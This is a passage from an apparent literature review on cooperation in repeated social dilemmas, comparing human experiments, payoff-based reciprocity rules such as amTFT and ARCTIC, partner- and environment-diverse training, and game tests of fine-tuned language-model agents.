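Cooperation depended mainly on the current payoffs and little on what the group had done before. A cooperative history did not increase cooperation even in the first round after a change. When T rose from 10 to 30, 40% of players cooperated in the next round, compared with 60% of those who began their session at T = 30. Players' expectations also changed immediately. They expected 88% of the others to cooperate before the first round at T = 10, and 49% before the first round at T = 30.

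Defection sometimes carried over from one game to the next. One of the four groups that went from T = 25 to T = 15 cooperated in only 9% of rounds at T = 15, while the other three cooperated in 78% to 91%. Another group drifted towards defection in its first Stag Hunt and kept defecting through both changes in T. Neither happened in the groups that switched between T = 10 and T = 30, where the Stag Hunt has a lower threshold.

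Random pairing made cooperation at T = 25 and T = 30 much harder than one would expect from the table of thresholds. Players could not single out a defector for punishment, so cooperation could be an equilibrium only if everyone who met a defector defected from then on, spreading one defection through the group. Under that norm, a player who always defects at T = 30 earns about 111 points in an average sequence, and a player who cooperates earns 120. The cooperator's advantage depends on all nine other players starting out as cooperators. If each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all nine do is only 39%. With one fixed partner, a 20% chance that the partner plays grim trigger would be enough to make cooperation the better choice.

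Other experiments did find carry-over. Duffy and Fehr describe one by Knez and Camerer, in which people first played a coordination game with seven effort levels. The lowest effort in the group determined how well the group did. People who had established an efficient precedent in this game cooperated more in a later Prisoner's Dilemma. The effect depended on how similarly the strategies were described in the two games. Rusch and Luetge also found higher cooperation after coordination games.

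Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reports that cooperation carried over from an easier Prisoner's Dilemma to a harder one. Both games have S = 12, T = 50 and P = 25, but R is 48 in the easier game and 32 in the harder one. At a continuation probability of 0.75, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.16 in the easier game and 0.81 in the harder one. People who played the easier game first cooperated more in the harder game than people who started with it, and the difference persisted. Playing the harder game first did not reduce cooperation in the easier one. The draft gives no cooperation rates, so the size of the effect is unknown, and only 16 people played in each order.

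In Chang's experiment, people kept the same partner for a whole sequence, so they could respond directly to a defection. Their first game already rewarded defection in each round, so it could teach them to reciprocate under temptation, which a Stag Hunt gives players little reason to learn. This seems the most plausible explanation for why the results differ from Duffy and Fehr's, but no experiment has changed only the matching.

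Similar descriptions cannot be enough for carry-over, since Duffy and Fehr kept the action labels and every payoff except T the same. But they showed the two payoff tables in different colours, which made the change hard to miss, and they acknowledge that some players may have changed their behaviour because they thought the experimenters expected them to. The number of rounds also matters. Knez and Camerer's Prisoner's Dilemma had a known end, so fully selfish players would have no equilibrium reason to cooperate, and the extra cooperation must have had another source.

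Two further experiments suggest that any carry-over is limited. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* varied the continuation probability while keeping the payoffs fixed. People mostly cooperated when the probability was high and defected when it was low, though they cooperated somewhat more just after a switch from high to low. In *Multigame Contact and Cooperation*, Montez, Roux and Thöni had people play two repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, either with the same partner in both or with a different partner in each. Those with a single partner linked their strategies across the games, but average cooperation did not change systematically.

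When T fell from 30 to 10, cooperation in Duffy and Fehr's groups rose from under 10% to 90% in a single round, because everyone could read the new payoff table. An agent that cannot observe the payoffs and learns only from rewards would adapt more slowly, because it would first have to try cooperating again.

### A running account of the partner's gains

Some researchers have trained agents, including language models, to reciprocate. Others give the agent a rule defined in terms of payoffs, which it can apply in any game once it has the necessary information. One such rule is Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

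1. Before play, the designers train two pairs of policies by self-play. Agents that each receive the sum of both players' rewards learn a cooperative policy, and agents that receive only their own learn a selfish one.
2. During play, the agent follows the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's actions with what that policy would have done. If they differ, it simulates the game forward from both actions. It adds the difference in the partner's average reward to a running debit.
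3. When the debit exceeds a set limit, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the lost cooperation costs the partner more than the debit, multiplied by a safety factor above 1.
4. The agent then clears the debit and cooperates again.

In the games with R = 20, S = 0 and P = 10, a single defection gains the partner 5 at T = 25 and 10 at T = 30. With δ = 5/6, one round of punishment lowers the partner's payoff by 8.3 and two rounds lower it by 15.3. If the safety factor is just above 1, deterring defection therefore takes one round at T = 25 and two at T = 30. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best to cooperate if permanent defection would lower its payoff enough. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their condition reduces to δ > (T − R)/(T − P), which is almost exactly the condition for grim trigger.

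Because the agent returns to cooperation after every punishment, a partner that never stops defecting can exploit it again each time. At T = 30, the agent would average 6.7 points per round with such a partner, compared with 10 if it always defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the last.

They tested amTFT in *Coins*, where picking up a coin of the partner's colour earns 1 point and takes 2 from the partner. Two amTFT agents earned 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish agent, amTFT scored −14 and an unconditional cooperator scored −56. An agent paired with amTFT earned 65 points by cooperating and 32 by defecting, while an agent paired with an unconditional cooperator earned 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting.

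A version of grim trigger that compared actions instead of rewards scored only 2 with a copy of itself, because it treated any departure from the expected action as a defection, even a different route to the same coin. With amTFT, a different route adds nothing to the debit on average, because it doesn't change what the partner earns.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then paired untrained learners with fixed partners in *Coins*. The learners came to exploit partners that always cooperated but to cooperate with amTFT agents. Results are less clear in a modified *Pong*, where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. In the summary table, amTFT's partners earn 2.5 points more by cooperating than by defecting, but in the full tournament results they earn −4 either way.

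These experiments vary the partner. Only the rule carries over to a new game, so the designers must train both policies again. The agent also needs to observe its partner's actions, know its partner's rewards, and have either a simulator of the game or an accurate model of future rewards.

The rule also fails to protect the agent when T is below 20. In the Stag Hunt with T = 15, a partner that hunts hare while the agent hunts stag earns 15 instead of 20. Its debit is therefore negative, and the agent never punishes it. The agent would keep hunting stag alone for 0 points per round, although hunting hare would give it 10. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed amTFT for games in which cooperators can gain by defecting, so the Stag Hunt is outside its intended use. But an agent moving between the two types of game would need a different safeguard in the Stag Hunt.

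### Risking what cooperation has earned

*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents ARCTIC, a method that tracks the agent's own payoff. The agent acts on a mixture of two beliefs, one that the other player will do whatever hurts the agent most and one that the other player will reward cooperation with more cooperation. The weight on the second belief is the agent's risk capital, which can rise to 1.

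After each round, the agent takes its expected payoff and subtracts its minimax value, the most it can guarantee itself against any opponent. It divides the difference by the game's payoff range and adds the result to its capital. The minimax value is P in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so cooperating increases the agent's capital if the other player cooperates and reduces it if the other player defects.

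Roman and colleagues argue that even a tiny initial risk can lead to full cooperation because the gains compound. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 0.75, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 0.25, so cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.25 and raises its partner's by 0.75. Suppose the partner starts by defecting and then cooperates with the probability the agent used in the previous round. If the agent cooperates with probability 1% at first and afterwards risks only what it has won, that probability triples every second round and reaches 100% in the eleventh.

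They trained neural-network agents separately for this Prisoner's Dilemma and for a Stag Hunt with R = 1, S = 0, T = 0.75 and P = 0.25. The table gives average scores over 100 rounds. Mutual defection scores 25 in both games, while mutual cooperation scores 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt.

| Agent and partner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner with a copy of itself | 25.0 | 99.5 |
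| Ordinary learner with a defector | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| ARCTIC with a copy of itself, starting capital 0 | 34.1 | 27.0 |
| ARCTIC with a copy of itself, starting capital 1 | 45.4 | 73.4 |
| ARCTIC with an ordinary learner, starting capital 0 | 24.8 | 94.3 |
| ARCTIC with a defector, starting capital 0 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC with a defector, starting capital 1 | 24.6 | 24.6 |

In the Stag Hunt, the ordinary learner's cooperation succeeds only with a willing partner. It cooperates almost perfectly with its copy, but when its partner defects, it keeps hunting the stag alone, at a loss. ARCTIC avoids that loss, and when paired with an ordinary learner, it soon earns enough capital to cooperate.

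Two ARCTIC agents that start without capital both play safe at first, so neither earns a surplus until one happens to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, they scored barely higher than if they had always defected. Starting with the maximum capital raised their score to 73.4 and lowered an agent's score against a defector by only about a quarter of a point, roughly the loss from one round of cooperating alone. A designer would therefore have little reason to start agents with zero capital in a long game.

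The agent needs to know its minimax value, the range of payoffs and what counts as cooperating. These are easy to supply in matrix games, but Roman and colleagues acknowledge that they are harder to obtain in larger environments, where cooperation is a long sequence of actions. Their neural networks also had to learn each game separately, so the scores measure how well one method performs in two types of game, not how well a trained policy transfers from one to the other.

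ARCTIC would protect an agent from the hare hunter that amTFT tolerates, because the agent's capital falls whenever it hunts alone. But ARCTIC can accept an unfair share. In the T = 30 game, an agent that always cooperates with a partner who cooperates 55% of the time averages 11 points. This is just above its minimax value of 10, so its capital keeps growing, even though the partner averages 24.5. An amTFT agent would punish that partner, since the debit grows by 10 with every defection. Roman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it to future work.

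### Valuing the partner's payoff according to trust

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, propose an agent that they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

its own payoff + b × its partner's payoff,

where b is the probability it assigns to its partner following the same rule. With more players, it adds a similar term for each. This is a prosocial reward with a weight that depends on the evidence about each partner. In the T = 30 game, where cooperating costs 10 and gives the partner 20, the agent cooperates when b is above 1/2. If the cost is 1 and the benefit 3, it needs b to be only above 1/3. The agent can therefore respond to new payoffs immediately, without learning a new strategy.

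The agent starts with b = 0.5 and divides the remaining probability among the other types it might meet. In the main simulations, these are selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's equally. After each action, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, allowing for a small chance that the action was a mistake. Suppose a partner moves first in the game with cost 1 and benefit 3, and the chance of a mistake is 2.5%. If the partner gives, b rises to about two-thirds. If the partner keeps the money, b drops below 5%, because reciprocators and altruists would both normally have given.

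The same refusal is weaker evidence of selfishness after the agent has itself refused to give, because a reciprocator would then also have reason to withhold help. To tell a reciprocator from a selfish partner, the agent must estimate what its partner believes about it, which could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid that chain by having the agent work out what an outsider would conclude from the events both players saw, and use that as its estimate of the partner's beliefs.

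In testing, the agent faced a stream of decisions in which no two were exactly alike. In each, one player chose whether to give resources to others, and the costs, benefits and number of options changed each time. The options had no labels, so a player could identify the cooperative one only from its payoffs. Strategies such as tit-for-tat cannot work directly here because they require the cooperative action to be specified in advance.

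The simulations used evolution instead of reinforcement learning, with more successful types becoming more common in a population of ten. Selfish players were the most common type when each pair interacted fewer than three times, and reciprocators were the most common when each pair interacted three or more times. With nine interactions per pair, reciprocators remained the most common type at error rates up to about 30%. They also prevailed when no pair interacted twice, if players could observe enough of each other's behaviour. Mistakes in observation were more damaging, and selfish players took over once the error rate reached 7.5%.

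Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also ran their reciprocating agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and compared it with tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies. The cooperative fixed strategies broke down when the error rate exceeded 10%, while the agent still did best at error rates of 20% to 30%. It tolerates more errors because it judges each defection in light of the other player's record. It treats a single defection after a long run of cooperation as a likely mistake, but withdraws cooperation after a defection in the first round.

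Of the three rules, this one was tested most directly on changing payoffs, because the same agent faced new costs and benefits in every decision. But the stream contained no Stag Hunts. Only one player chose at a time, so players never had to guess what another would do.

The agent also needs to know every player's payoff from every option, how often players make mistakes, and which types it might meet. In the simulations, its list of types included every type in the population. A partner with a motive not covered by the list, such as one that cooperates only while the stakes are low, could look like a reciprocator until the stakes rise.

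## Training on many environments and partners

Researchers can vary an agent's training so that memorising stops working, instead of giving the agent a rule for when to cooperate. An agent that always trains in one kitchen with one partner can earn a full score by learning a fixed route and relying on its partner to do the same. When the kitchen or the partner varies, the agent earns more reward by responding to where things are and what its partner is doing. Researchers have mostly varied the map or the partner and kept the payoffs the same.

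### One partner, many layouts

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides, and both earn a reward while they stand on different green squares. In self-play, a pair might settle on the red agent going up and the blue agent going down. If another training run settled on the reverse, agents from the two runs walk to the same square and earn nothing. Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains an agent with partners from different runs and different stages of training, so the agent can learn to go wherever its partner doesn't, but only for one arrangement of squares.

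Cross-environment cooperation (CEC) instead keeps a single partner, a copy of the agent, and moves the green squares and starting positions in every episode. On the fixed layout, which they had not trained on, CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.931 together, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. In a harder version with two valid pairs of squares, CEC scored 0.404 on the fixed layout, compared with 0.251 for FCP and 0.083 for self-play, both of which had trained on that layout. On new arrangements, CEC scored 0.446 and the others about 0.005.

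Changing the map helps agents work with new partners, probably because a convention like "red goes up" is useless when the squares move. The pair instead needs a rule based on relative positions, such as taking the nearer square. Separate training runs are more likely to arrive at the same relative rule than at the same arbitrary convention.

### Generated kitchens

The main experiments use *Overcooked*, which has five standard kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 others:

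1. It picks the walls of one standard kitchen at random and removes everything else.
2. It places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point on walls that the agents can reach.
3. It adds a second set of these objects on any remaining walls.
4. It places the agents at random, one on each side if a wall divides the kitchen.
5. It rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees, and discards any whose objects are in the same places as in a held-out kitchen.

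The comparison methods were FCP, ordinary self-play with PPO, and E3T, which makes some of the partner's actions random and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. Each of these agents trained on one of the five standard kitchens, while CEC agents trained on none of them. Every method had 3 billion training steps and six runs. Averaged over the five kitchens, CEC agents still scored higher with partners from other runs than the agents that had trained there did.

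On 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T agents earned no reward. This is weak evidence about their ability to cooperate, because an agent that cannot find the pot will fail with any partner. The test kitchens are also only partly new, because the same generator made the training kitchens and it reuses the walls of the five standard kitchens.

Agents from different runs could also score well together because they happened to learn the same habit, such as always circling clockwise. To check for this, Jha and colleagues paired agents trained by different methods and treated the choice of method as a game, with the pairs' scores as payoffs. In a simulated population where higher-scoring methods spread, the mix moved towards CEC or a fine-tuned version of it. The fine-tuned version trained for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, which raised its scores there but lowered them in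 new kitchens.

Eighty people then played short rounds with the agents, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens. CEC agents, which were new to these kitchens, scored higher with people than FCP agents that had trained there, but lower than E3T agents. Participants nevertheless preferred CEC agents as partners and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the CEC agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way. This norm may have lowered their scores when the human player had a poor plan.

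Agents in these kitchens share rewards, so no partner can exploit an agent that steps aside. In Chicken, an agent that always gives way lets its partner get the higher payoff every time, and CEC training does not train it to stop.

When Jha and colleagues varied partners as well as kitchens by adding E3T's random partner actions to CEC, the average score on the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They think the combination needs larger networks and longer training, because its training reward was half that of CEC alone. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) develops a method for varying both partners and kitchens and tests it on the same standard kitchens and 100 generated ones.

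The number of partners also matters less than how differently they behave. In *PopGen* (2026), more diverse training populations raised team reward with new partners, although the gains levelled off. FCP's population in *Overcooked* consisted mostly of agents that fetched onions, and the agent trained with that population earned no reward with its worst new partner.

### Partners with different social preferences

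When interests conflict, one way to produce varied partners is to give them different preferences. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained four bots to maximise

own reward × cos θ + partner's reward × sin θ,

with θ set to −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The first bot is mildly competitive, the second selfish and the other two prosocial. The researchers then froze the bots and trained a selfish agent to do as well as it could with them. Finally, they tested this agent, without further learning, on Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners, several of which reciprocate.

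The games were a Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = P = 2), a Chicken game (R = 3, S = 2, T = 5, P = 0) and a Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1). Players walk around a map collecting green resources for cooperation and red ones for defection, and the mix they carry when they meet determines their payoffs. They meet repeatedly within an episode. The five-player game *Externality Mushrooms* has incentives like those of Chicken.

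The scores below use Melting Pot's scale from 0 to 1, on which random agents scored 0 in every game.

| Game | Trained with varied bots | Trained with selfish bots | FCP with varied bots | FCP with selfish bots | Selfish agent from self-play and population play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.754 |
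| *Externality Mushrooms* | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.660 |

Varied preferences produced the best score only in the Stag Hunt, and by just 0.02 over three training runs. Behaviour changed more than the scores suggest, since even selfish agents that had learned to hunt hare scored 0.85. Unlike those agents, the agent trained with varied bots mostly hunted whichever animal its partner hunted.

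The bots' different preferences made them varied enough to teach this. Applying the threshold formula to each bot's adjusted rewards gives 0.68 for the competitive bot, 0.5 for the selfish one, and 0.18 and 0.11 for the prosocial ones. The same population can therefore contain both committed stag hunters and committed hare hunters, and to do well with both, an agent has to pay attention to which kind it has met.

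In Chicken, the agent also learned to respond to its partner, but it did so by defecting against cooperators. Varied training made it more adaptable but not more cooperative. It also scored lower than the agent trained with selfish bots. Madhushani and colleagues attribute the lower score to test partners that mostly defected and sometimes cooperated.

The method failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every trained agent defected whatever its partner did. With these payoffs, a bot at 60° or 75° does better by cooperating, even with a defector, and a bot at −15° or 0° does better in each encounter by defecting. The bots learned to do this unconditionally, so an agent lost nothing by defecting on them. To learn conditional cooperation, the agent would have needed partners that reciprocate, like the amTFT agents whose partners learned to cooperate in *Coins*.

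All of these tests change the partner but keep the game the same. Madhushani and colleagues trained separate agents for each game, so even the Stag Hunt result doesn't show whether learning to read a partner would help if the game became riskier.

### Training against a partner that might let you down

A designer can train an agent against a worse version of its current partner instead of building a population of partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which all agents receive the same reward but each is penalized for its own effort. An agent can therefore gain by leaving the work to its partner. This free-riding can go unnoticed in training because the partner has learned to do the work, but it shows up when two free-riders are paired.

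Their agent values a policy at the minimum, over all partner behaviours p, of

expected payoff against p + (1/τ) × KL(p, the partner's actual policy).

KL divergence measures how far p departs from the partner's actual behaviour. When τ is close to 0, the penalty for any departure is prohibitively large, so the agent maximises its ordinary expected payoff. As τ rises, the agent prepares for larger departures. The agent's choices are also somewhat random, but the calculations below leave this out.

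Suppose both players earn 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. If its partner contributes 90% of the time, a risk-neutral player does best by never contributing. A strategically risk-averse player contributes part of the time to guard against the partner stopping, which would otherwise leave it with nothing. Qu and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games of this general type, the players' effort costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium once τ exceeds a constant divided by δ².

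The theorem limits the difference between the players' efforts, but both can still contribute little. This matters if the task succeeds only when both contribute. With the same reward and cost, the task is then a Stag Hunt with R = 0.6, S = −0.4 and T = P = 0. The table gives the best contribution rate in each game with a partner that contributes 90% of the time.

| Risk aversion τ | One contributor is enough | Both must contribute |
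|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 64% | 52% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% |

Caution discourages free-riding in the first game, where contributing guarantees a payoff of 0.6 whatever the partner does, but it discourages cooperation in the second, where only defecting is safe.

This largely reconciles the results with the argument by Ganguly and colleagues that aversion to variable returns raises the cooperation threshold in a Stag Hunt. An agent averse to variable returns dislikes variation from any source, including chance events in the environment, while a strategically risk-averse agent guards only against its partner's choices. But in a one-step matrix game with a fixed action, the partner is the only source of variation. The formulas are also similar. Entropic value-at-risk, the measure that Ganguly and colleagues start from, takes the worst case within a fixed KL distance, whereas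 Qu and colleagues allow any distance but penalize larger distances. The two groups reach opposite conclusions mainly because different actions are safe in the games they study.

Qu and colleagues train neural networks this way by giving each agent an adversary that plays the partner's role. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for straying from the real partner's current policy. They trained agents 30 times each with this method, SRPO, and with independent PPO in a small kitchen. Delivering an onion added 10 to both agents' rewards, while moving subtracted 0.2 from the mover's reward and collisions subtracted 2. With PPO, one agent always ended up standing still while the other worked, and two idle agents from different runs achieved little when paired. With SRPO at τ = 10, both agents worked. They got higher rewards in training than the PPO pairs and did about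 as well with partners from other runs as with their own. With small values of τ, one agent still let the other do the work.

This kitchen resembles the game in which one contributor is enough, because one agent can deliver onions alone. In *Tag*, where two chasers share a reward for catching a runner, SRPO scored slightly lower in training but higher with new partners and a new runner. In a small version of the card game *Hanabi*, its scores fell less than PPO's when partners changed. Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of language models to debate school mathematics problems. In all six pairings of different models, SRPO increased the share of problems that both models answered correctly, with the largest rise from 71.1% to 84.8%. The table suggests that SRPO would do harm in tasks that heavily penalise an agent for cooperating alone, but none of these tasks do so.

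### From a matrix to a grid

Adding space and movement can also stop agents from learning to cooperate. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) studies a Stag Hunt with R = 25, T = P = 2 and S = −1 on a five-by-five grid. The game has eight variants, in which the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement are each either predictable or random. When its movement is predictable, the stag walks towards the nearer agent.

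In five of the eight variants, pairs of PPO agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, they almost always foraged, for a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. The stag moved randomly in all three, but it also did so in one variant where the agents hunted. Yasir and colleagues attribute the foraging to complexity, but the number of random elements doesn't predict the outcome. Agents foraged when only the stag's movement was random, yet they hunted when both starting positions were random and the stag moved toward them.

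Foraging is not the risk-dominant equilibrium under the payoffs Yasir and colleagues use, though they describe it that way. The cooperation threshold is 3/26, or about 0.12, well below 1/2. They also measured the payoffs that trained hunters and foragers received on the grid, which give similar thresholds. The averages below are rounded.

| Version | R | S | T | P | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
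| Intended matrix | 25 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Random stag movement | 15.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| Random stag movement and agent starts | 10.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| Everything random | 8.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 |

The grid reduced the reward for hunting together, since even trained hunters often failed to catch the stag jointly, but it barely changed how reliable a partner needed to be for hunting to be worthwhile. Distrust is therefore a poor explanation for the foraging. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it settled on foraging in these three variants even though it had no partner to distrust. More likely, foraging gets reinforced first because plants stay where they are, while two agents seldom reach a wandering stag together by chance.

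A payoff curriculum helped, while tuning the learning settings and training for 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000 did not. Yasir and colleagues removed the reward for foraging and added a small penalty per step for 500 iterations, then restored the original game for another 500. The agents kept earning far more reward than foraging could provide, even though they were still learning and collecting plants was rewarded again.

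## Language-model agents tested outside their training games

An experimenter can test a language model on any game that fits in a prompt, without training it on that game, because the model receives the rules, payoffs and past moves as text and gives its choice as text. The networks in the previous section, by contrast, could not move from a grid Stag Hunt to *Overcooked*. A language model can also respond to new payoffs at once, as Duffy and Fehr's participants did when they read a new payoff table.

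Transfer between games is easy to test in language-model agents but hard to interpret. A language model's pretraining text usually includes a great deal about game theory, fairness and betrayal. If the model is then trained on one game and cooperates in another that it has never played, the game training may not have contributed to that cooperation.

### Cooperation that was there before training

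In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often unmodified models cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between teams. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B in 36% to 46%, depending on the story around the game, and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 62% to 70%. Hsing and colleagues attribute LLaMA's high rate to its earlier post-training, which they could neither control nor observe. A model that cooperates 65% of the time after fine-tuning may therefore have gained about 40 percentage points if it started at Qwen's rate, or little or nothing if it started at LLaMA's.

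Measuring forward transfer requires an untrained baseline, which for a language model is the same model's score on the same prompt before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also changes how reliably the model follows the answer format and how long it deliberates, and either can change its score. A stricter comparison uses a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training but no reward for cooperating.

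The wording matters too. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites work by Lorè and Heydari showing that the context around a strategic choice can influence what language models do. Experimenters often leave out the game's name and give the actions neutral labels, but a model may still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoff table. Changing only the payoffs, as described earlier, is a better check than removing names and labels.

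### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a model on one matrix game and tested it on others. They used Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Each prompt gave the payoff table and both players' last moves, and asked for the action that would earn the highest score. It labelled cooperation "action1" and defection "action2" and never named the game. The model learned by PPO from one of several rewards, including these:

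- The game reward was the model's own payoff.
- The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The deontological reward was −3 if the model defected after its opponent had cooperated, and 0 otherwise.

In the main experiments, the model played against a tit-for-tat opponent. With the game reward, it learned to defect, even though constant defection earns about 1 per round against this opponent and constant cooperation earns 3. The training therefore seems to have credited each move with little beyond its immediate payoff. With the utilitarian reward, the model learned to cooperate, and with the deontological reward, it learned not to defect against a cooperator.

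Tennant and colleagues then froze the models and tested them on the same game and four others: a Stag Hunt, Chicken, a coordination game whose players prefer different outcomes, and a game in which maximising the combined payoff can require defecting. The opponent moved at random, and the actions had new labels, "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection.

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all five games, even where defecting would have served its trained goal better. In its training game, cooperating adds 2 to the combined payoff whatever the opponent does, so a model that always cooperates earns the same reward as one that maximises the total. The model learned the simpler rule of always cooperating, and followed it in the other games whether or not it maximised the combined payoff. Tennant and colleagues give a similar explanation, and add that the model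 may have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account.

In all five games, the deontological model almost always cooperated after its opponent cooperated and mostly defected after its opponent defected. This pattern of conditional cooperation persisted when the payoffs changed. The reward could have taught the model only to cooperate after cooperation, because both actions earned 0 after a defection. The retaliation may have come from earlier training, or the model may have learned to repeat its opponent's last label, which avoids every penalty and requires no understanding of the payoffs.

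Further tests make the second kind of explanation plausible. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, and they concluded that the models had attached fixed meanings to the two labels. In prompts without a payoff table that mentioned a game or another agent's move, the fine-tuned models also tended to pick labels in the pattern they had learned, although neither action was cooperative there. Cooperation had the lower-numbered label in training and in the main tests, so a preference for lower numbers could carry over to "action3". Making "action4" the cooperative choice would separate that preference from a response to the payoffs.

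The random opponent also limits the conclusions. Its last move does not predict its next one, so reciprocating cannot earn a better response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each act of cooperation earns the model 1 point less than defecting would. The tests therefore show that the model follows a rule, but not that the rule would sustain cooperation with a partner that responds.

An and Du (2026) object in *MoralReason* that the number of training steps and the similarity between training and test games make it hard to prove that agents learned anything general. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason about moral dilemmas, and its choices on unseen dilemmas moved towards the intended moral framework. The dilemmas have no payoff tables, but the test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training set. Each also called for a single decision with no partner to respond, so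 the result provides little evidence about cooperation.

Tennant and colleagues also trained models for 500 episodes on the game reward, then for another 500 on a moral reward. Cooperation partly recovered during training, and in later tests these models played much like those trained on moral rewards alone. They did not train models in the opposite order, which would have tested whether models retain what they learn from moral rewards.

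### Training on a collective reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model on tasks much less like the test games. The 120-billion-parameter model works as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists with the same weights. They communicate through a message board and share files. The 147 training environments cover software, science, finance and other fields, and a time limit favours organisations that work in parallel.

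Training gave every agent the same credit for the organisation's total reward, without estimating individual contributions. As the agents trained on these shared-reward tasks, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%.

Zarov and colleagues then tested copies of the model, saved at successive points in training, on several games it had not trained on. In the Stag Hunt, eight agents chose between stag and hare in each of three rounds. The hunt succeeded only if at least six chose stag, while choosing hare guaranteed 4 tokens. Over training, the share of stag choices fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of rounds in which the group coordinated fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

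A hunter needs at least five of the other seven to join. The table shows how quickly the chance of that falls as the others become less reliable, assuming each chooses independently. The last column gives the reward a successful hunt must offer for hunting to match hare on average, assuming a failed hunt earns nothing.

| Chance that each other agent hunts | Chance that at least five of seven hunt | Break-even reward for a successful hunt |
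|---|---|---|
| 98% | above 99.9% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 85% | 4.7 |
| 70% | 65% | 6.2 |
| 56% | 34% | 11.9 |

Once stag choices fall to 56%, choosing hare is sensible unless a successful hunt yields about three times as much as hare. The written reasoning from step 180 follows the same logic. After a first round in which only four agents had hunted, one agent noted that it would need at least five others to join it, called this a risky bet and chose hare.

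The average also hides differences between groups or rounds. If each of the eight agents hunted independently with probability 56%, six or more would hunt in only 24% of rounds, or about 0.7 rounds in three. The reported figure is twice that, which suggests that some groups kept hunting almost unanimously while others gave up. A small increase in caution could cause this, because if three agents choose hare in the first round, the hunt fails and the other five have a reason to switch.

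### Trust, selfishness or something else

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made the agents' cooperation more conditional but did not make them selfish. They argue that cooperation survives where someone enforces it or the game rewards it, and declines where it depends on trust. As evidence, they cite the agents' reasoning in the Stag Hunt. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to between 96% and 100% from step 150 onwards, while explicitly self-interested language did not increase.

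This evidence is weaker than it seems. An agent that prefers a guaranteed payoff is looking after its own reward, even if it doesn't describe this as self-interest. As the discussion of prosocial rewards showed, caring less about others also raises the cooperation threshold in a Stag Hunt. A drop in stag choices could therefore reflect less trust, less concern for others, or both. What a model writes before it chooses may also be a poor guide to what determined the choice.

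A public goods game should be more informative, because keeping one's tokens is tempting even when everyone else contributes. Average contributions were 49% of the endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. The collective reward would have seemed to teach generosity if training had stopped at step 100, and the opposite if it had stopped at step 150. Contributions did not change significantly between steps 50 and 200.

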